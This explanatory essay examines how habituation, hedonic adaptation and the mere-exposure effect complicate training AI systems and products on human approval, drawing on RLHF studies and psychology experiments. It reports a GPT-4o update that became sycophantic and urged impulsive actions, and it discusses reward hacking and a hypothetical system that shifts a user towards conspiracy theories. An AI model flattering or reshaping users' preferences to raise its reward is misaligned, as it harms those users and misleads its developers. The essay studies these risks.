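# Habituation, mere exposure and superstimuli when human reactions are the optimization target

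## Human reactions as an optimization target

Optimizing something means searching its possible versions for the one that scores highest on a chosen measure. For a bridge, the measure might be strength per ton of steel, but for many other products it is how people respond. A reaction-based target is an objective defined by human responses to an output, such as liking, clicks or approval ratings. A snack company varies the salt, sugar and fat in a recipe and keeps the mixture that tasters rate highest. A news site shows visitors competing headlines for the same story and keeps the one that draws the most clicks. A mastering engineer, who prepares the final version of a recording, raises its volume so that it makes a stronger impression beside other tracks. A chatbot company collects users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies and trains the next version to earn more thumbs up.

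Human reactions are awkward to measure against because they depend on what a person has encountered before. Repetition weakens some reactions through habituation, a decline in response to a repeated stimulus that isn't caused by tired senses or muscles. Repetition can also strengthen a reaction, as in the mere-exposure effect, where people like something more only because they have encountered it before. An exaggerated stimulus can draw a stronger response than the natural stimulus the response exists for, and is then called a supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus. Researchers first studied these effects in animals and in people looking at pictures, eating or listening to music. The effects now matter for AI too, since developers train models on human approval.

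### How a model learns from approval

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave it a clear early form at OpenAI. Their task was to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit, and they began with a language model that had already learned to write summaries by imitating human ones. Then came three steps, which a team can repeat as often as it likes:

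1. People compare outputs. Paid labellers read a post with two candidate summaries and picked the better one. The released data hold 64,832 of these comparisons.
2. A reward model learns to predict the choice. A reward model is a model trained on human comparisons or ratings to predict which output people will prefer, then used as a training signal. This one took in a post and a summary and produced a single number.
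3. The summarizer trains to raise that number. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the summarizer so that high-scoring summaries become more likely.

The standard rule for connecting scores to choices in the second step is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. It makes the probability that a person prefers one output to another depend only on the gap d between the outputs' scores: P = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). With a gap of 0, each output has a 50% chance of winning. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring output wins about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P. A pair that the model orders correctly with a gap of 2 contributes about 0.13 to that average before dividing by the number of pairs, while a pair ordered wrongly with the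 same gap contributes about 2.13, so the worst mispredictions have the largest effect on training.

Comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, because only the gaps between scores enter the formula (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Adding ten points to every output's score leaves every prediction the same. Stiennon and colleagues chose to set the zero at the average score of the human-written summaries.

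In the third step, the training score is the reward model's score minus a penalty, β × log(p/p₀), where p is the probability of an output under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the penalty's strength. An output that has become a hundred times more likely than at the start gets a penalty of about 4.6β. Stiennon and colleagues added the penalty to keep the summarizer from drifting towards outputs unlike any the reward model had seen.

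Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate people. Part of the general advantage of models trained this way came from their longer summaries, but most of it remained when the team controlled for length.

Liu and colleagues describe essentially the same pipeline as today's standard. One reason they give for it is that most people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, which still come from people reacting to pairs of outputs. People also do this work for frontier models. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic lists "preference selection"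 among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve its models.

### Approval as evidence and approval as the quality

A reader's high rating of a medical answer is evidence that the answer is good, but the answer is right or wrong regardless of the rating. If it recommends a dangerous dose in a warm and confident tone and most readers like it, those readers are mistaken, and a doctor can show them why.

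Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the original post to someone who could not read that post, and the summary could always be checked against it. An earlier project had produced summaries that its labellers liked but its researchers thought poor. So the new team wrote detailed instructions, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Training labellers this way required some idea of a correct judgment that was separate from what they happened to like.

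The separation also appears in how companies combine their training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the correctness of answers and whether users like them as separate considerations. It explains what went wrong with a late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The small group of users who tried the updated model in advance seemed to like it. But it also flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company could call the result a mistake despite its users' approval because it had other standards for judging the replies.

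A joke is harder to correct, because it's difficult to see what could make it funny if nobody would ever laugh at it under any conditions. Philosophers call properties like this response-dependent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives the general form: x has the property M if and only if a subject S would have response R to x in circumstances C. Being disgusting fits this schema, but being circular fits only if one cheats by defining S as a perfect detector of circles. On this view, people's amusement is part of what makes a joke funny and their pleasure is part of what makes a melody good, rather than just evidence of these qualities.

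That position is contested. King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, separates two versions of it. In the dispositional version, a dish is delicious if it tends to give pleasure to normal people in normal conditions. King objects that many normal people in normal conditions could be wrong about what is delicious or beautiful, though they could hardly be wrong about what is red. In the fittingness version, a dish is delicious if pleasure is the appropriate response to it. This allows for people to be wrong, but it doesn't explain what makes a response appropriate. Some people also say that a painting is beautiful but that they don't like it, and that seems to make sense.

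The dispute matters less for an optimizer, because ratings record the responses people had, not the responses that would have been fitting. Whatever the right theory of beauty is, a system trained on ratings of melodies is optimized for beauty in the dispositional sense. A developer could hire critics as raters, but the system would then be optimized for the critics' responses.

Low agreement between judges can mean different things depending on what they are judging. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which compiles figures on how far people agree about various qualities of writing, reports an agreement of 0.12 for crowd ratings of how funny 10,000 short texts were, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement that low about a medical answer would be a reason to check a textbook, but with jokes it may simply mean that people find different things funny.

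Reward models also seem to have more trouble here. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests them on pairs of texts matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length, so that the texts differ mostly in taste. It reports that performance dropped by 42 percentage points, and interprets this as a sign that preference training mainly teaches models to detect errors. In *LitBench* (2025), a reward model trained on Reddit readers' preferences agreed with people about which of two stories was better 78% of the time, but on freshly generated stories it disagreed with them 40% of the time. Before the researchers filtered the data for length, the model mostly preferred the longer story. More readers could expose that shortcut, but fiction has no equivalent of the doctor who could overrule them.

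When approval is only evidence of quality, a shift in people's ratings of the same answer is a change in the measurement, and a developer can recalibrate it. For a joke or a melody, the reaction is itself the target, so a shift in the reaction changes what the developer is optimizing for. Most real outputs combine the two cases. A chatbot's reply contains facts that people can check and a manner that they can only like or dislike, and a single thumbs-up covers both.

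### Writing exposure into the reaction

The circumstances in the schema above include whether the person has heard the joke before. Let h be a person's exposure history, meaning what they have already seen, heard or eaten, how often and how recently. Let r(x, h) be the reaction to output x of a person with exposure history h. The reward models described above omit h. They take a prompt and a response and return one score, as if everyone had the same exposure history.

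Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make a more general objection to this assumption. They replace the single reward function with a family of them, one for each "cognitive state" a person may be in. A cognitive state includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Exposure history is narrower, but the system's actions alter it too, because every snack, song or reply a person receives becomes part of h before they receive the next one.

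Two separate problems follow from the notation. One is that the x that maximizes r may lie outside anything people normally meet, even if h never changes. Suppose that liking rises with sweetness from the sourest fruit to the ripest. Someone picking fruit will stop at the ripest one, but a manufacturer with refined sugar can keep going, into a range where the fruit data don't show where liking starts to fall, if it does. This differs from reward hacking, which raises a reward model's score in ways that people do not approve of, because here people do approve. In AI training, the penalty on drifting from the starting model restrains such a search, though only by lowering the score of unusual outputs.

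The other problem is that r can change with h while x stays the same. There is large-scale evidence of something close to this for chatbots. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public site where a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". They kept only the 1,260,967 votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total, and for the same pair their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for repeat voters as well as across the pool, so a change in who was voting cannot account for all of it, though the log identifies voters by network address, which is a rough way to follow a person. The models were fixed, but the prompts and answers varied, and the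 log does not include their text. Chen and colleagues checked for harder prompts and for changes to the site, and neither explained the rise.

Meanwhile, the ranking hardly changed. In 2024, the stronger model of a pair won the same share of decisive votes from month to month. These two results are compatible if growing experience lowers every output's score by the same amount, so that r(x, h) = q(x) − c(h), because c(h) cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Training on comparisons is therefore protected only from changes that all outputs share. If people tire of one output with repetition but come to like another more, the difference between the scores changes, and so can the preference.

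A small example has this form. Item A, perhaps a catchy jingle, scores 8 on first hearing and loses 1 with each further exposure until it reaches 2, where it stays. Item B scores 5 at first and gains 0.5 with each further exposure until it reaches 7, where it also stays. If h is the number n of earlier exposures to the same item, then r(A, n) = max(8 − n, 2) and r(B, n) = min(5 + 0.5n, 7).

| Exposure | A's score | B's score | A's running total | B's running total |
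|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 5.5 | 15 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 21 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.5 | 26 | 23 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | 33 | 37 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | 35 | 44 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 | 37 | 51 |
| 9 | 2 | 7 | 39 | 58 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 41 | 65 |

A easily wins any test in which people meet each item once. If the scores are treated as rewards in the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, a gap of 3 means that about 95% of raters choose A. The two are level by the third exposure, their running totals meet at the fifth, and after ten exposures B leads by 65 to 41 in total. More raters would not help a developer who ran only the single-exposure test. They would measure the first reaction (the response on first contact) more precisely, but not the lasting reaction (the response after repeated contact). These numbers are invented, but *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent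 impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) also found that a lead shrank with exposure. A warm, relationship-seeking chatbot was initially 11 points ahead of a colder one in engagingness, but only 4 points ahead by the twentieth session.

In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed a version of the same error. It said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

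One possible remedy is to add up the reactions as they occur, which favours B in the table. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective. Their initial reward objective instead scores every later moment by the person's preferences at the start, which gives A ten times 8, or 80, and B only 50. For a jingle, the real-time sum looks like the better guide, since the listener at the tenth hearing is the one who has to hear it. It looks like a worse guide in Carroll and colleagues' own example, where Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but will come to want them if a system shows him enough. His first reaction is worth −100 and each later one +100, so a system that maximises the real-time sum will convert him whenever there are more than two rounds. Adding h to the notation makes it possible to state which of Bob's reactions a system should count, but whoever sets the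 objective still has to choose.

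## Habituation and hedonic adaptation

The jingle in the table above lost a point at every hearing until it reached 2, and a rest between hearings would not have changed this. Real reactions fall at different speeds, some recover after a break, and a change of flavour or tune can revive a response within minutes. These details affect how much fading reactions limit an optimizer.

### Habituation and its tests

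Habituation is a learned decrease in response to a repeated stimulus. A dog that barks at a new doorbell may hardly lift its head after thirty rings. This is habituation if the dog has learned that the bell doesn't matter, but not if its ears have lost sensitivity or its muscles have tired.

Thompson and Spencer drew up the first list of habituation's behavioural characteristics in 1966. Researchers who study habituation in many species met in 2007 to revise it, and Rankin published the revised list in *Habituation revisited*. It keeps most of the original points and adds one on long-term effects. Four of the characteristics are easy to see in a dog that barks at a doorbell. The barking declines with repetition until it levels off. It returns, at least partly, if the bell stays silent for a while, which researchers call spontaneous recovery. It also returns if something else happens before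 the next ring, such as a tray crashing to the floor, which is called dishabituation. This shows that fatigue did not cause the decline, because the crash gives the dog's ears and muscles no rest. The decline also generalizes to similar bells, but much less to a knock on the door.

Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, set out all ten characteristics of the revised list. Several of them concern the timing and strength of the stimulus:

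- Frequent repetition makes a response fall faster, but also makes it recover faster.
- A weak stimulus loses its effect sooner than a strong one, and a very intense stimulus may show no visible decline.
- Repetition still has an effect after the response has levelled off, because it can delay the recovery.
- After several rounds of decline and recovery, the decline comes faster.

Thompson and Spencer's list mostly describes reflexes, where the stimulus comes before the response. Lloyd and colleagues apply it to rewards, which come after the response and are meant to strengthen it. Animals will work just to switch on a light, but they work less and less for it within a session. Fullness could explain such a decline if the reward were food, but it can't when the reward is a light. In Lloyd and colleagues' own experiments, animals that received the light more often responded less, whereas animals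 working for food usually respond more when food comes more often. They suggest that rewards lie on a continuum, with food and water near one end and mild sights and sounds near the other, and that the mild ones lose their effect soonest. They count smiles and praise among the everyday rewards that fade quickly, though the evidence is weaker for praise than for lights. In studies they cite, people whom an experimenter had praised before a task improved less when praised during it, but the designs could not separate habituation from a satisfied need for approval.

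People also habituate to food. In *Sensitization and habituation of motivated behavior in overweight and non-overweight children* (2008), children aged 8 to 12 worked for macaroni and cheese or pizza, and their effort gradually declined. It recovered when the reward changed to chocolate, even though the children were fuller by then, so fullness cannot explain the whole decline. Overweight children habituated more slowly than the others.

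Satiation, a decline in enjoyment from recent consumption, overlaps with habituation, and some researchers treat satiation for one particular food as a special case of it. But habituation can reduce any response, including one that involves no pleasure, such as turning towards a noise. Hedonic adaptation concerns lasting conditions. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic adaptation*, define it as a reduction in the emotional intensity of favourable and unfavourable circumstances, and their examples include noise, imprisonment, disability and greater wealth. People can take a break from chocolate, but not easily from a pay rise or an injury, so their first reaction to such conditions usually has no chance to recover.

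### Why enjoyment falls

In the standard experiment on satiation with food, people taste several foods and rate how much they like each one, eat one of them until they choose to stop, then taste and rate them all again. Liking falls much more for the food they ate than for the others, which researchers call sensory-specific satiety. Redden (2015) reviews the evidence in *Desire over Time*. The extra decline also extends to foods that share the eaten food's flavour, texture, shape or smell. It peaks a couple of minutes after eating and has hardly diminished an hour later.

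Redden gives three reasons why fullness can't be the main cause of the drop in liking for a food as people eat it. Liking drops within minutes, before digestion could have much effect. A new food can restore salivation at once, which is why people who feel full after the main course still want dessert. The size of the drop also does not closely follow the food's calorie, fat or protein content.

Some of the decline depends on how people think about what they are consuming. In one experiment, people ate the same assortment of jellybeans but tired of them less quickly when the labels named flavours, such as cherry or lemon, than when they just said "jellybean". In another, people looked at a photograph of a beach for five minutes and then marked on a scale how often they had seen it. The researchers had altered the scale's range so that some people's answers fell near the top. These people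 enjoyed the photograph less when they saw it again, though they had seen it no more than anyone else. People with amnesia also show less satiation, and imagining eating a food can be enough to produce some.

The causes of satiation can be grouped into three kinds: feedback from the body, such as a stretched stomach; changes in perception, such as a taste that seems duller with each bite; and reflection on one's own consumption, such as the judgement "I've had a lot of this". These causes can operate together, and the same number of exposures can produce different amounts of satiation. In the notation of the previous section, r(x, h) depends partly on what a person remembers of h and how they describe it to themselves, and a log of what a system showed them would not record either.

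*Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (2022) distinguishes three patterns in individuals' enjoyment, which can stay flat, decline steadily, or drop rapidly at the start. A person's pattern for one stimulus helped predict their pattern for another, and for the same stimulus later. It also predicted whether and when they would choose the experience again. Need for cognition, roughly how much someone enjoys thinking, accounted for some of the differences between people.

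These patterns make averages misleading. Suppose half an audience keeps giving a song 8 out of 10, while the other half drops from 8 to 2 after the first hearing. The average falls from 8 to 5, though nobody rated it 5. A producer who replaced the song for everyone would take it away from the half who still liked it.

### How long recovery takes

Redden compares two experiments with very different results. In one, women ate the same macaroni and cheese meal five times, either daily for a week or once a week for five weeks. The daily group habituated faster and ate less, while the weekly group showed no satiation across the five meals, which suggests that a seven-day gap was enough for full recovery.

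In the other experiment, people listened to the chorus of a favourite song 20 times in a row. Their enjoyment dropped sharply, and three weeks later it had apparently hardly recovered. Responses to the macaroni recovered much better, even though the meals were only a week apart.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The women ate one meal at a sitting, while the listeners heard the chorus 20 times without a pause, probably continuing well after they had tired of it. According to the habituation list, repetition beyond that point delays recovery, but frequent repetition speeds it, so no one could have predicted from the criteria alone which effect would be stronger. The measures also differed. The first experiment recorded how quickly the women habituated to the meal and how much of it they ate, while the second recorded listeners' ratings of the song.

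Memory also seems to have mattered. When the listeners came back after three weeks, the researchers asked half of them to list television shows they had seen since the first session, and the other half to list musicians they had heard. According to Science Codex's *Sick of the same old thing?*, a reprinted university press release, those who listed television shows still disliked the chorus, and some were angry that the experiment had ruined a song for them. Those who listed musicians had almost completely recovered. Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009) conclude in *Variety Amnesia* that people construct satiation partly in the moment, and could reverse some of it by recalling the variety they have had, but don't think to do so. However, listing musicians may also have led people to think of the chorus as part of a pleasant study about music and rate it more generously, and one exercise after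 three weeks doesn't show that the pleasure lasted.

Outside the laboratory, people seem able to keep liking a song for a very long time. The World Economic Forum's *Why you never get sick of listening to your favourite song* (2018) reports a survey in which about 86% of 204 people said they listened to their favourite song daily or a few times a week. However, the survey asked only about current favourites, and someone who had tired of a song would have named a different one. It therefore shows that people keep liking some songs despite heavy repetition, but not how many songs they tire of. Repetition can even increase liking at first, as in the mere-exposure effect.

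Preference for variety also depends on the rate of consumption. Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*, found that people who consumed without a pause preferred a variety of items to repeating one item, even one they liked better. When the researchers slowed the rate, the preference reversed because people's enjoyment of the favourite had time to recover.

### The hedonic treadmill

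In 1971, Brickman and Campbell extended the idea of fading reactions from single experiences to whole lives. Their theory of the hedonic treadmill says that good and bad events change people's happiness only briefly before it returns to neutral. They compared this to how a nose stops noticing a smell. In their theory, people judge their circumstances against what they are used to, so a better life stops feeling better once they are used to it. People keep pursuing happiness because they wrongly expect the next goal to make them permanently happy.

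Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman tested the theory in *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978) by comparing 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not happier than the controls, and they took significantly less pleasure in a series of ordinary events. The researchers attributed this to contrast with the peak experience of winning, which made small pleasures seem smaller. A second study found that existing differences between people who buy lottery tickets and those who don't did not explain the results. The paralysed people idealized their past, which did not help their present happiness.

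Textbook versions of the result often made it stronger than it was. Diener, a leading researcher on happiness, wrote in an influential 1984 review that quadriplegics were no less happy than anyone else. Yet when Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, recalculated the 1978 figures, the injured group was about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls, a difference that most psychologists would call large. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.)

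The lottery result was also weak for other reasons. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB*, a chapter on subjective well-being (people's own evaluations of their lives), points out that the winnings were modest, the samples were small and nobody replicated the study. With 22 people in each group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly 0.9 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a real but moderate gain. The researchers also interviewed each person only once, so they did not know how happy the winners had been before winning.

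*Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), a much larger study, got a different answer. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draws and compared large-prize winners with matched players, so that only chance determined which of them won. The winners were more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade, with no sign of the gain fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Money therefore had a lasting effect on how people evaluated their lives, but a weaker effect, if any, on how they felt from day to day.

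Diener and colleagues had already proposed five revisions to the treadmill theory:

1. People's usual level of happiness is above neutral. In a large international survey, 80% of respondents called themselves very or quite happy.
2. The usual level differs between people, partly because of inborn temperament.
3. Pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction each have their own level, and they can move in different directions.
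4. The usual level can change. Over 17 years, 24% of a representative German sample moved significantly away from their early level, and 9% moved by about two standard deviations or more.
5. People adapt to the same event to different degrees, and some don't adapt at all.

The evidence for the last two revisions came mainly from panel studies, which survey the same people year after year and so record their satisfaction before and after an event. The Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* summarizes results from German and British panels. The table combines these with the results Diener and colleagues report and the housing evidence in the Replication Index chapter.

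| Event | Average course of satisfaction afterwards |
|---|---|
| Marriage | Life satisfaction rises, then returns to its earlier level within about two years |
| Death of a spouse | It falls, then recovers over seven or eight years, though not quite fully |
| Divorce | It does not fully return to its earlier level |
| Unemployment | It falls and stays low while the person is out of work |
| Disability | It falls by a moderate to large amount, with little recovery over about seven years |
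| Moving to a better home | Satisfaction with housing stays higher, but overall life satisfaction barely changes |

Researchers dispute some of these results. Earlier panel studies found that unemployment reduced well-being even after people found new work, but according to Replication Index, this did not hold up in studies with better controls. Many people who became disabled were also old and in declining health, so their failure to recover is weaker evidence of how younger people adjust. Averages also hide large differences between people. Those who reacted most positively to marriage tended to remain above their earlier level years later, while others were permanently worse off.

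In a randomized experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, extremely poor families received prefabricated houses to replace shacks of cardboard and tin. Their satisfaction with their housing rose substantially and stayed up, while their satisfaction with their quality of life rose but returned to its original level within about 28 months. Replication Index suggests that people stop paying attention to their house, so they overlook it when they evaluate their lives as a whole but judge it accurately when asked about it. If so, an optimizer would reach opposite conclusions about whether the houses were worth building, depending on whether it used people's ratings of their housing or of their lives.

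### Does adaptation limit what a reaction-based target can deliver?

The hedonic treadmill suggests an argument about systems rewarded for human reactions. Reactions to anything constant fade to a baseline, so to keep their reward from falling, these systems must supply ever more change, such as sweeter snacks or more flattering replies, and people end up no better off.

In a simple model of habituation, a person's reaction to a stimulus is s − a, where s is the strength of the stimulus and a is the level the person is used to. In each period, a moves a fraction k of the way towards s. If k is 0.2 and a starts at 0, a constant stimulus of 5 produces reactions of 5, 4, 3.2, 2.6 and so on towards zero. To hold the reaction at 5, the system must keep raising s by k × 5, or 1 unit, every period.

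The escalation is endless only because adaptation in the model is complete. If a instead moves towards 60% of s, a constant stimulus keeps 40% of its initial effect. Holding the reaction at 5 then requires s to rise only towards 12.5, since 40% of 12.5 is 5. With 90% adaptation, s rises towards 50. Partial adaptation therefore limits the escalation, but the limit may still be too high to be reassuring, such as ten times the starting sweetness for a snack recipe.

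The evidence above favours partial adaptation in many domains, but it is more about major circumstances such as marriage and housing than about snacks or chat replies. If Lloyd and colleagues are right about mild rewards, the small pleasures of a feed or chatbot may fade more completely than the benefits of a better income. Their evidence comes mainly from short sessions with animals, so we can't infer from it how people will react to compliments after a year.

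Reward also depends on faded reactions only in some systems. A news site that counts its regular readers' clicks every day will get fewer clicks as they tire of a style of headline. A reward model of the kind described earlier gives a compliment the same score the tenth time as the first. Users may enjoy the tenth one less, as they seem to with a warm chatbot, but their boredom doesn't lower the score, so it creates no pressure to escalate. Training on comparisons also weakens the pressure, because boredom that affects all outputs equally doesn't change which one people prefer, as may have happened in the Chatbot Arena votes.

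When the reward does fall, a system can raise it by switching to something else instead of increasing the intensity, because satiation is largely specific to what people have just consumed. If seven songs score from 8 down to 5 in steps of 0.5, and each recovers fully in a week, playing one a day gives an average of 6.5 indefinitely without making any song louder or catchier. The best song, played every day, would start at 8 but might sink well below 6.5. The drawback of the rota is that it includes songs people like less than their favourite. Redden makes the same point about restaurants, where someone who is bored with the best one has to trade down. The rota also depends on recovery, which the chorus experiment suggests is not certain even after three weeks.

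Variety can also serve an optimizer's interests better than the person's. In one study that Redden cites, people ate over 40% more when a four-course meal was varied. A company that measures sales would count that as a success, even if it set back diners who were trying to lose weight.

Breaks are easier to provide than variety, but people rarely choose them. People getting a massage tired of it less quickly when it was interrupted, yet beforehand they chose to have no interruptions. People also eat faster than is best for their enjoyment when they set their own pace. They misjudge the direction of change as well. People who ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week expected to like it less but came to like it more. A developer who asked users to choose between a continuous product and one with pauses would probably remove the pauses, even if users would have enjoyed the product more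 with them.

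## Mere exposure

The growing taste for the unfamiliar yogurt counts as a mere-exposure effect only if repetition alone caused it. Coming to like a neighbour after many friendly chats does not count, because the chats are pleasant in themselves.

### Zajonc's experiments

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), Robert Zajonc, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, gave an old idea its standard form. He proposed that repeated exposure to something is enough on its own to improve a person's attitude towards it. By "mere" exposure he meant any condition that just makes the thing accessible to perception, with no reward attached.

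Some of Zajonc's evidence was correlational. He gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In 82% of the pairs, the word they chose was the more common one in print. Students also tended to prefer the flowers, fruits and vegetables with the most common names. But he pointed out that the causation may run the other way, since people may grow many roses because they like them.

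To find out which way the influence ran, Zajonc controlled the exposure. In the first experiment, 72 people practised pronouncing words he presented as Turkish. Each word appeared on a card for about two seconds at a time, and came up 25, 10, 5, 2 or 1 times, or not at all. Zajonc then told the participants that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess, on a seven-point scale, whether each meant something good or bad. He rotated the words across participants so that each one appeared equally often at every frequency, which meant that the result could not come from some words sounding more attractive than others. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them twice or less. If exposure made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096.

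Practice also makes a word easier to say, and people might have liked that ease. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at, and found the effect for 11 of the 12. He then used yearbook photographs of men, asked participants directly how much they might like each man, and found the effect for nine of the 12 faces.

The gains in liking were roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of exposures, n, so that liking is L(n) = a + b log n. Going from 1 exposure to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100. For a word someone has already seen 1,000 times, ten more exposures add less than a two-hundredth of that amount. Zajonc used this reasoning to explain why other researchers had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. A logarithm never decreases, but he left open whether liking falls after enough repetitions.

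### How large the effect is

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. If half of a group saw a picture often and the other half rarely, this correlation would put the two halves' average ratings about half a standard deviation apart. A random person from the first half would then rate the picture higher than a random person from the second about 65% of the time. Many other features of a picture could outweigh an effect of this size.

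In *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017) analyzed 268 curves from 81 articles relating exposure to liking. Liking rose with exposure at first, but the gains shrank in a way that fits an inverted U, which climbs to a peak and then falls. The simplest such curve is L(n) = a + bn − cn², where L is liking after n exposures, and it peaks at n = b/2c. If b were 0.2 and c were 0.005, liking would peak at 20 exposures and return to its starting level at 40. A negative squared term does not prove that liking eventually fell, though, because fitting this formula to a curve that only flattens, like Zajonc's logarithm, also produces one.

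The inverted U appeared for visual stimuli but not for sounds, so it would be risky to apply an average number of "safe" repetitions from pictures to jingles. Daniel Berlyne's two-factor theory, covered in the next section, explains the curve as growing ease with the stimulus competing with growing boredom.

### Why familiarity might please

Zajonc's own explanation was that people and animals are wary of anything new and relax when nothing bad follows. He cited a young raven that stared at an unfamiliar object from a perch for hours before approaching it. He also measured people's skin conductance, which rises with arousal, while they looked at his invented words. Their responses shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight exposures. Words that first appeared late in the session still produced strong responses, so people had not simply become used to the experiment. These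 results are consistent with Zajonc's explanation, but habituation would produce the same decline whether the initial response was fear or interest.

Other theories explain the effect by fluency, the ease with which people process something. In one version, ease is pleasant in itself. In another, the misattribution theory, people don't realize they have seen a picture before, so they mistake the ease of taking it in for liking it. This theory predicts a stronger effect when people are unaware of the exposure, but several later experiments found a smaller effect or none in that case. It also doesn't explain the results of *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*. In its six experiments, people's liking for repeated letters, non-words and abstract images rose more when they also rehearsed them mentally.

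Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that neither family accounts for two known patterns. Exposure has a larger effect when people see many items mixed together than when they see one item on its own, and it raises liking more for neutral and pleasant things than for unpleasant ones. They propose that repetition makes an item salient, meaning it stands out from the others around it. If so, the effect depends on how often someone sees an item relative to the others.

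In earlier experiments, people rated Chinese characters they had seen nine times at 0.77, on a scale from −3 to 3, when the other characters had appeared only three times, and at −0.02 when the others had appeared 243 times. Those ratings come from different experiments, so Mrkva and Van Boven tested directly whether liking depends on relative exposure. Some participants saw items 1, 3 or 9 times, and others saw items 9, 18 or 27 times. The first group, for whom nine exposures was the most, liked the items they saw nine times better than the second group did, and the absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. Making an item stand out by its shade of grey, without showing it more often, also increased liking.

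The salience account also predicts that exposure strengthens both positive and negative reactions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that repetition multiplies a person's initial rating by 1.2 and then adds 0.3. A rating of 2 rises to 2.7, and a neutral 0 rises to 0.3. A rating of −1.5 doesn't change, because the two effects cancel, and −2.5 falls to −2.7. Repetition would then lower ratings that start below −1.5 and raise those that start above it.

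The evidence for this part is mixed. In Mrkva and Van Boven's first experiment, ratings moved further from neutral with exposure, even after controlling for the rise in liking. In the second, that effect disappeared under similar controls, and exposure did not significantly raise liking. Mrkva and Van Boven suggest that an extra task, in which participants searched for one particular item, may have diluted the effect. People liked the item they searched for much more than the rest, which fits the salience account, although finding a target may also be rewarding.

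### Good paintings and bad ones

If familiarity alone could make people like a picture, great paintings might owe much of their reputation to how often people see them. To investigate this, James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, counted in 2003 how often 132 Impressionist paintings appeared in the university's library books. He then asked people to choose between pairs of similar works by the same artist. Adults tended to prefer the painting that appeared in more books. Children's choices showed no such pattern, which suggests that adults had acquired the preference through exposure. But adults differ from children in other ways too, and publishers may reprint better paintings more often.

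Cutting then reversed the exposure during a course by showing students the lesser-known painting in each of 51 pairs four times and the better-known one once. He showed the slides at the start of 21 classes, for about two seconds each and without comment. At the end of the course, students chose the better-known painting 48% of the time, compared with 57% in an earlier class that had not seen the slides.

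The paintings were the same for both classes, so differences in their quality cannot explain the nine-point shift. Quality could still explain some of the preference that remained. The two classes were two years apart, and Cutting did not assign students to them at random. All the paintings were by admired artists, so seeing them more often may have helped students notice real merits.

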